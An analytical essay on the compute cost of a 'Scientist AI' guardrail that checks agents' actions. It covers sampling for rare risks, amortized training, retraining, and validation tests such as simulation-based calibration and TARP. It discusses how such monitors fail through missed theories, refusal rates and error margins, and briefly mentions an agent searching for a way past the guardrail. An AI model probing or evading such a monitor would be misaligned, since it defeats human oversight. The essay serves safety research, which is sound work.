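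Under one option in the 2025 plan, the system could counter an attack on the guardrail by generating explanations and synthetic examples during the query and using them to revise the network's probability estimates. If that means updating the weights on 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each, it would take about 150 times as much compute as the direct check, not counting the compute needed to generate the examples.

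### How many samples a small risk takes

Ten sets of statements may be enough when the explanations mostly agree about the answer, but they are far too few if the risk comes from a theory that is rarely drawn. If a theory has a posterior probability of 0.001, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 draws.

Estimating a risk takes more draws than finding it. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001. The simplest method draws a theory, uses it to simulate what happens and records whether harm occurred. The standard error, as a fraction of the true probability p, is

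√((1 − p) / (p × n))

With p = 0.001, a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 draws.

The system needs fewer draws if the Predictor gives the probability of harm under each theory, because the program then doesn't have to simulate a yes or no. Suppose harm has a 10% probability under one theory, which has a posterior probability of 1%, and zero probability under all the others. The overall risk is still 0.001, but the only remaining source of noise is how often the dangerous theory is drawn. So p in the formula becomes 0.01, and about 10,000 draws are enough. The 2026 design averages this way.

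A good proposal distribution reduces the number much further. Suppose the Explainer proposes the dangerous theory half the time instead of 1% of the time. The system corrects for this by giving each such draw a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, as DINGO does when it reweights its samples. A relative error of 10% then takes only 100 draws. If the Explainer always includes the theory among its statements, the system does not need random draws at all. It can ask for the theory's probability, the probability of harm if it is true and the probability of harm if it is false, and combine them:

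0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001

That takes three passes. It works when only a few statements matter, since 20 yes/no statements already have about a million combinations.

The number of passes therefore depends mostly on the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the run-time system to look for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer to the particular question. This would favour the dangerous theory in the example, because learning whether it is true would remove about 59% of the uncertainty (entropy) about harm. A poor Explainer is worse than none. If it proposes the theory once in 10,000 draws, reducing the relative error to 10% takes a million draws.

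Harmless actions take the longest to check by simulation. If an action has a 20% chance of causing harm, 14 simulated outcomes give at least a 95% chance of seeing harm once or more. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.001, the system needs about 3,000 simulated outcomes without any harm. Most of an ordinary agent's actions are harmless, so a guardrail that relied on simulation would use most of its compute on actions it approves.

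More draws reduce only the sampling error. If the Predictor gives the dangerous theory a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimate approaches 0.0001 as the system makes more draws.

### Trading training for query time

A developer can reduce the work at query time by training the network for longer. The clearest measurement of this trade-off is in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained networks to play the board game Hex, and the networks searched through possible moves before playing, as AlphaGo does. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until there was no search left to remove.

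This makes the compute per query, q, proportional to T^(−1.2), where T is the training compute. For N queries, the total T + N × q is lowest when T = 1.2 × N × q, so training should take about 55% of all compute. If the expected number of queries rises a hundredfold, the best T rises about eightfold and each query takes about a twelfth as much compute. Under this rule, a guardrail that checks billions of actions would justify a very long training run. But the exponent comes from Hex, which has fixed rules and a definite winner, and nobody has measured it for a Predictor.

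Language models can also do some of the work before a question arrives. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models reason about a context in advance and write down what they inferred. On mathematics problems, the models then reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the compute at question time. When several questions shared a context, the average cost per question, including the preparation, fell by a factor of 2.5. This is amortization on a small scale, and the saving depends on how predictable the questions are from the context.

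In another experiment, Karan and Du (2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*) measure what it takes to run MCMC on text at query time. They draw answers from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results. Lowering a model's temperature has a similar effect on single tokens but not on whole answers. Suppose a model starts 40% of its answers with A, always followed by the same continuation, and 60% with B, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations. Raising each token's probability to the power of 4 makes the model choose A 16% of the time. Applying that power to whole answers instead increases this to 99.5%, because each answer that starts with B has a probability of only 6%.

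There are far too many possible answers to compute these shares directly. Instead, the program writes an answer in blocks and repeatedly picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects each new version with a rule like the Metropolis rule from the lawn example. On the MATH500 benchmark, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8% without any training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 78.5%.

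Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when answers average 679 tokens. This factor grows in proportion to answer length, so for answers four times as long it would be about 35. GRPO uses its extra compute during training, and the resulting model needs no extra compute to answer. Power sampling therefore probably takes less total compute than GRPO for a few hundred questions, but almost certainly takes more for millions.

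Later work has tried to reduce this overhead. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an estimate of how promising each next token is, and reports answers more than ten times as fast as with MCMC. In 2023, Hu and colleagues had already trained a network to sample from such a distribution directly for the next sentence of a text, using a GFlowNet loss with a power of the original model's probability as the score.

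In *Proof Flow*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of training to mathematical proofs, with the stated aim of moving the computation for sampling more suggestions from query time into training. They fine-tuned ReProver, which suggests proof steps in the Lean language and is based on a network with about 350 million parameters. At test time, the search had 30 seconds and considered eight suggestions at a time, compared with ten minutes and 64 suggestions in ReProver's usual evaluation. Under the tighter limits, the fine-tuned model solved substantially more theorems than the original.

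However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on known proofs did as well or better. The test set had only 20 theorems, and the best GFlowNet runs solved nine of them before getting worse with further training. Ho and colleagues also trained the GFlowNet on correct proofs, so the experiment does not show that it could have found them itself. The results are modest evidence that training can replace some search, but they don't show that learning from a score is the most efficient way to do it.

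Power sampling would be the wrong target for a Scientist AI because it would nearly eliminate a theory with a 1% posterior probability, as would a low penalty strength β in reinforcement learning. The experiments are still useful because they measure how much extra computation a sampler uses on text when the network alone doesn't produce the desired distribution.

### When new data arrive

The break-even formula counts T only once, but new data change the posterior. Suppose the dangerous theory from the earlier example has a probability of 1%, and a new experiment gives a result that is 1,000 times as probable under this theory as under the others. The theory's probability rises to 91%, and the probability of harm rises from 0.1% to 9.1%. A network trained before the experiment would still output 0.1% unless someone included the result in the query.

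The 2026 design keeps the dataset fixed during a training run, so the system can train on what people observe after deployment, including the effects of its own answers, only in a later run. Bengio and colleagues want this partly for safety, because training must not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Until then, the system can put new documents into the context of a query, once they have gone through the same contextualization step as the training data.

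These options require vastly different amounts of compute. The table is for a new 10,000-token report and the 100-billion-parameter network from the earlier training estimate. The lower figure for retraining is based on the compute for ordinary pretraining, and the higher one on 22 times as much, for four 100-token explanations per statement. The fine-tuning figures also include the factor of 22.

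| How the system takes in the report | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, shared with all other new data |
| Fine-tuning on the report once | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fine-tuning on the report mixed with nine times as much old text | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Putting the report in the context | 2 × 10¹⁵ for each query |

Mixing in old text is a common way to keep a network from losing what it learned earlier. On these numbers, fine-tuning takes less total compute than putting the report in the context once there are more than about 660 queries that need the report, or 66 if the old text is left out. Storing the intermediate results for the report would reduce the compute needed to use the context, since the network would read the report only once.

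The context can hold a few relevant reports but not a year of scientific papers, so something has to select the right ones for each question. The Predictor also has to compute during the query how the new evidence changes the probabilities of its theories. Making these inferences in advance, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, could help when many questions concern the same report.

Under Bayes' rule, updating on the old data and then on the new data gives the same posterior as updating on everything together, so fine-tuning could in principle use the old network as the prior for the new data. But the old network's errors carry over. Suppose it gives the dangerous theory a probability of one in a million, when the correct value is 1%. Evidence that favours the theory by a factor of 1,000 then raises that probability to only 0.1%, instead of 91%. Retraining from scratch might correct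 the error, but it might also repeat it.

How often a developer has to retrain the network depends on the questions it is used to answer. A guardrail for laboratory work in a fast-moving field might be out of date within months, while one that checks ordinary office software could last longer.

### Checking every action of an agent

A guardrail has to answer queries about every action the agents propose. Suppose the agents in a large deployment take a billion actions a day, each involving 2,000 tokens of new text the agent reads or writes. The guardrail is a network the same size as the agent's. It processes the same 2,000 tokens and evaluates two harm queries, one about the proposed action and one about a safe default. The table also includes sets of five explanatory statements, using the token counts given earlier.

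| Sets of statements | Guardrail tokens per action | Guardrail compute relative to the agent's | Time until queries have used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,060 | 1.03 | 15 days |
| 100 for 1% of actions | 2,320 | 1.2 | 13 days |
| 100 for every action | 28,000 | 14 | 26 hours |
| 10,000 for 1% of actions | 28,060 | 14 | 26 hours |
| 10,000 for every action | 2.6 million | 1,300 | 17 minutes |

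The last column compares the compute used by the queries with that of the pretraining run in the earlier example. With direct checks, the guardrail roughly doubles the compute for running the agents, and the queries use as much compute as the pretraining run in about two weeks. This is expensive, but a company that can afford the agents could probably afford it. With 10,000 sets for every action, the queries would use dozens of times as much compute as the pretraining run every day, and nobody would use such a system. A smaller guardrail would reduce all these figures, but it would still have to be accurate enough.

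Each check also has to be more precise when there are more actions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the limit for a single release from a limit on the total increase in risk over a deployment, and suggest dividing the total among the releases. If the log-odds of harm may rise by 0.7 in total, which about doubles a small probability, then each of 1,000 actions may add 0.0007. The guardrail would have to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.10007%. If the system estimates the two probabilities separately, reducing the sampling error from 10% to 0.07% takes about 20,000 times as many draws. Using the same draws for both greatly reduces the number needed, because theories under which the action makes no difference cancel out.

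Proponents reply that most queries will not need this treatment, and that the system can give difficult queries more time or refuse them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a Scientist AI would estimate how far to trust its own answers and could reject a question when its answer is unreliable. The table shows that giving difficult queries more time adds little compute if they are rare and the Explainer is good. Giving 1% of actions 100 sets of statements adds about 13% to the guardrail's compute. With a poor Explainer that needs 10,000 sets, the same 1% of actions takes more than ten times as much compute as all the direct checks together.

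Refusing takes almost no compute but interrupts the agent's work. If a task takes 100 actions and the guardrail refuses 1% of them independently, 63% of tasks will have at least one refusal. Under the 2025 plan, the system can refer such cases to people. At a billion actions a day, it would refer ten million cases. If each took two minutes, reviewing them would require about 42,000 people working eight hours a day. A guardrail that checked only high-stakes actions, such as payments or changes to security settings, would refer far fewer cases.

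Either way, the system has to identify the difficult queries from a quick first answer and an estimate of that answer's error. If the Predictor gives a dangerous action a very low probability of harm and a narrow margin of error, the guardrail approves the action after two passes, without running the slower methods.

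## What does it cost to check the answers?

A guardrail that approves an action based on a quick estimate relies on that estimate being close to the posterior. Developers must therefore measure how far off the network's answers are, which takes compute and labour on top of the training run. Where a simulator exists, amortization makes checking much faster. But nobody has a simulator for the whole world, and checks that work without one can easily miss a dangerous theory that the network left out.

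### What a low loss and a good test score leave open

In the coin example, a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.437. We know this only because there are two kinds of coin. On a real problem, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so a loss of 0.454 might come from a perfect network or from one that relies only on the most probable theory. When a network learns from a score, the loss covers only what the network proposes, so it can reach zero even if the network misses half the posterior.

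Developers can also measure the network's *calibration* by testing it on questions whose answers they know. When a calibrated network gives statements a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. But a calibrated network can still be far from the posterior. In the lawn example, it rains on half of all days, so a network that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though the posterior probability of rain is 0.708 when the grass is wet and 0.119 when it is dry. Log loss does distinguish the two, at 0.69 for this network and 0.52 for the posterior. Developers can use it to rank two networks, but it doesn't show how far the better one is from the posterior.

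### Checks that use a simulator

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that needs no reference posterior. Suppose a network infers a disease's transmission rate. A program draws a true rate from the prior, simulates an epidemic with it, draws 100 samples from the network's posterior for that epidemic, and counts how many are below the true rate. As in the coin example, the true rates among simulated epidemics that produce the same data follow the exact posterior. If the network's posterior is also exact, the true rate is distributed like one more sample from it, so every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

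After many repetitions, the distribution of the counts also shows what is wrong. If the network is overconfident, its posteriors are too narrow, so the true rate often falls outside them and the counts pile up near 0 and 100. If the posteriors are too wide, the counts pile up in the middle.

With M simulated datasets and L draws for each, the check takes M × L posterior draws. Talts and colleagues mostly used M = 10,000 and L = 100, which is a million draws. The radio astronomy network described earlier draws 5,000 samples in under a tenth of a second, so it would process 10,000 datasets in at most 17 minutes. A per-query method that takes three minutes per dataset would need three weeks on one machine. Simulating the datasets takes under two minutes if each takes a hundredth of a second, and a week if each takes a minute. Radev and colleagues report that such checks take seconds with a trained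 network, while repeating a slow method often enough can be infeasible. The break-even formula leaves out this advantage of amortization.

The check tests one number at a time, so it can miss errors in how several unknowns depend on one another. It also averages over the prior, so it guarantees nothing about any single dataset. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation on simulated surveys of HIV in Kenya. The counts from 1,000 surveys looked fine, but a more sensitive plot showed a small bias. They considered the method good enough for Kenya, where about 5.4% of people have HIV, but unsuitable for a country with 0.1%, because most samples there would contain no cases. A guardrail deals mainly with rare events, so it could have the same problem.

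*Coverage tests* measure how often a region that should hold, say, 68% of the posterior contains the truth, usually using the smallest such region. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* that a network can pass this usual version perfectly by ignoring the data and returning the prior. Their alternative, TARP, picks a reference point and measures what fraction of the posterior samples lie closer to it than the truth does. If the posterior is right, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

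For example, suppose the unknown is a temperature that is equally likely to be above or below zero, and we observe only its sign. A network that returns the prior puts half its samples on the wrong side of zero. We place the reference point far above zero on warm days and far below zero on cold days. The true temperature is then always on the same side of zero as the reference point, so fewer than half of the samples are ever closer to that point than the truth is. The network therefore fails the check, which it would pass if we used the same reference point every day.

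Lemos and colleagues prove that a network has the exact posterior if it passes their test for every way of choosing reference points from the data. The proof assumes the network gives some probability to everything the true posterior allows, and a network that has dropped a theory doesn't. In practice, researchers also try only a few ways of choosing the points, on a limited number of simulations.

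Such tests find faults. *Simulation based inference of the ionization history* (2025), on hydrogen in the early universe, ran TARP on 1,986 test cases and found a slight bias in both versions of its method. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 test cases with 500 draws each. On a wind-tunnel problem, the counts were uneven for every method it compared.

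Small omissions are harder to detect with a coverage test. *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026), a cosmology paper, used 1,205 simulations for its test. With that many, chance alone moves the measured coverage of a 68% region by about 1.3 percentage points. A network that drops a theory with 1% of the posterior probability shifts coverage by less than that. Checking individual simulations works better, because the network gives the truth almost no probability whenever the dropped theory is true. About 300 simulations have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

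### Checks that use a score

If developers can score any theory, they can compare the scores with the network's probabilities. The sample efficiency described earlier makes this comparison for the network's own draws. The network with zero loss and half the posterior missing has an efficiency of 100%, because the ratio of score to probability is 0.05 for both theories it proposes.

A better test for a GFlowNet includes theories from sources other than the network. We take any small set of theories, rescale the network's probabilities and the scores so that each sum to 1 within the set, and compare them. Z cancels, so we don't need to know it. This network passes on the two theories it proposes, because its probabilities and the scores both give shares of 60% and 40%. It fails when the set contains the first theory and the missing one, which has a score of 0.04, because its probabilities give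 shares of 100% and 0% while the scores give 43% and 57%.

Testing each theory takes only one score and one evaluation of the network, but somebody has to supply the missing theory. In the earlier search through 2⁴⁰ theories with one good one, a random sample of a million theories would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Published theories are a more promising source, but they can only reveal that a network has dropped something people already know, not that everyone has overlooked something.

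Comparing the answers with a long MCMC run doesn't require a list of theories, because the chain finds them. If each run takes an hour, 100 comparisons take 100 hours. Neighbouring draws in a chain resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of draws. If the correlation between draws falls by 10% with each step, 19,000 draws are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

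A chain can have a large effective sample size without having found every mode, because it may move freely around one mode and never leave it. Lemos and colleagues note that the standard convergence tests for MCMC measure the diversity of the samples and do not directly guarantee that they come from the right distribution. Talts and colleagues found that a widely used sampler gave biased results on a small model of eight schools until they rewrote the model in an equivalent form. A chain and a network may therefore agree and both be wrong, especially if the network learned from proposals that the chain supplied.

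### Checking statements about the world

Most of these checks require something that a Scientist AI would not have.

| Check | What it needs | Use for a Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration and TARP | Simulated data with known truths | Small artificial worlds |
| Importance weights | A score for every proposal | Only with estimated scores |
| Long MCMC runs | Scores, and chains that reach every mode | Small problems |
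| Calibration on real questions | Trusted answers | Questions that someone can settle |
| Coherence | Several related questions | Any statement |

Simulation takes an especially large amount of compute because the dataset is fixed. To test the posterior over theories, a program would draw a theory of the whole world from the prior and simulate all the texts and measurements that follow from it. It would then train a new Predictor on them, so a thousand repetitions would take a thousand training runs.

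This is feasible at small scale. Training a 10-million-parameter Predictor on a billion tokens of text, with 22 times the compute of ordinary pretraining, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a thousand of them takes 0.02% of the compute for pretraining the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. That would be a good test of the training method, but it would not verify the large network's answers.

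*Coherence checks* need neither a simulator nor trusted answers. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and "A and B" should never be more probable than A. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether they respect contradictions and entailments between claims. They also suggest comparing answers to factual questions with answers to questions about what people say. Checking a million claims with four 100-token queries each would take about 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain the example model.

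In the earlier example of the modified bacterium, suppose the Predictor gives the dangerous theory a probability of 1% and damage under that theory a probability of 50%, but gives damage a probability of only 0.1% when asked directly. These answers contradict each other, because the first two imply that the probability of damage is at least 0.5%. If the Predictor instead gives both the theory and damage a probability of zero, and no damage 100%, it passes every test but is still wrong. A Predictor that had learned nothing from its data and always answered from a coherent prior would also pass.

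Incoherence therefore proves there is an error but doesn't limit its size. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.1, at least one is off by five percentage points or more, but both could be off by fifty even when they sum to 1. Bengio and colleagues also describe training as removing inconsistencies, so good coherence is less informative afterwards, at least on claims similar to those in training. They expect systematic misunderstandings to violate some of these constraints, but they leave the empirical tests to future work.

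### How many tests a rare failure takes

Testing on questions with known answers can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If a system fails on a share p of questions, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, developers need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

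Running three million direct checks of 2,060 tokens would take about 0.02% of the example model's pretraining compute. Most of the effort would go into producing the trusted answers, which would take about 1,700 years of full-time work if an expert spent an hour on each. Mathematics and programming are much easier because computers can check many answers automatically, but accuracy in those fields is weak evidence of accuracy on questions such as whether a bacterium will damage farmland.

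It is hard to tell when a probability is wrong. If the Predictor gives an action a 0.1% risk and harm follows, the answer may still have been correct, so developers have to group many such answers and count the harms. With 10,000 actions, they would expect 10 harms if the true risk is 0.1% and 20 if it is 0.2%, which is about enough to tell the two apart. Nobody can run that test for catastrophes, because it requires letting the harms happen.

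The bound also holds only if the test questions resemble the ones the system will face. An agent looking for a way past the guardrail will not choose its actions at random. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a guardrail that checks a billion actions a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

Bengio and colleagues would reply that the harms they worry about require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 10,000 messages before severe harm spread to 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

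Independence matters here because one missing theory can cause all 10,000 errors. If the Predictor has no theory of how gradual influence harms people, it will underestimate the risk of every message for the same reason. The probability of all 10,000 errors is then the probability that the Predictor lacks that theory, which could be 1% or 50%.

They propose testing their argument by training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the argument, but they acknowledge that finding none would not prove it. Even with a perfect test for dangerous Predictors, about 300 independent training runs would have to produce none to show that the chance per run is below 1%. At full scale, this would multiply T by 300. Testing small Predictors would take far less compute, but larger ones may fail differently.

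### Margins, abstention and what they rest on

Proponents would handle such errors by combining the safety margins and abstention described earlier. The 2026 paper's argument for the margins uses two numbers, a bound on the error and the share of questions on which the error may exceed that bound. If that share is 0.1%, a guardrail that checks a billion actions a day could make errors larger than its margin on a million of them.

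Abstention also has to be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer leads to inaction and that inaction is the cautious choice. They say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. One such case is an agent controlling a power grid during a storm, where doing nothing may cause a blackout.

Developers need an estimate of the error to set the margins. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues propose training the system to judge how much to trust its own outputs, and the 2026 paper lists an explicit estimator of the error in the guardrail's risk estimates as future work. Such an estimator needs examples of errors, which can be found only by comparing outputs with reference answers. If each reference posterior took two GPU-hours, 10,000 of them would take 20,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the example model's pretraining run. That is little compute, but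 references exist only for small problems, and the estimator would have to generalize from them to questions about the world.

The 2026 paper also proposes a check that takes only one more query. The statement "the posterior probability of damage is below 0.1%" is either true or false given the data and the prior, so a user can ask the Predictor how likely it is to be true. A well-trained Predictor would answer with a middling probability when it lacks the compute to work out the posterior. But the same network gives both answers, and if it has no trace of the dangerous theory, nothing in it would cast doubt on the first answer.

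Developers could instead train several Predictors and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Training five takes five times the compute. If each independently has a 90% chance of missing a theory, there is still a 59% chance that all five miss it. The chance is higher if they share a dataset and an Explainer, since they will tend to miss the same theories.

If every theory the networks have found predicts some measurements badly, a theory is probably missing. Developers can look for such measurements without knowing what the missing theory is. This check fails when the known theories fit the data well. For example, two theories of the bacterium may agree on every laboratory result so far and disagree only about what happens on farmland. If the networks have found only one of them, no test on the existing data can reveal that the other is missing.

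The remaining option is to reserve some probability for theories nobody has thought of. Suppose developers reserve 1% and assume that damage has a 50% probability under such theories. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated risk of every release, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% blocks them all. A reserve of 0.1% adds only 0.05 points, so the guardrail can still approve most harmless actions. The history of scientific surprises might help developers choose between the two reserves, but it is probably too imprecise a guide to distinguish values that differ by a factor of ten.
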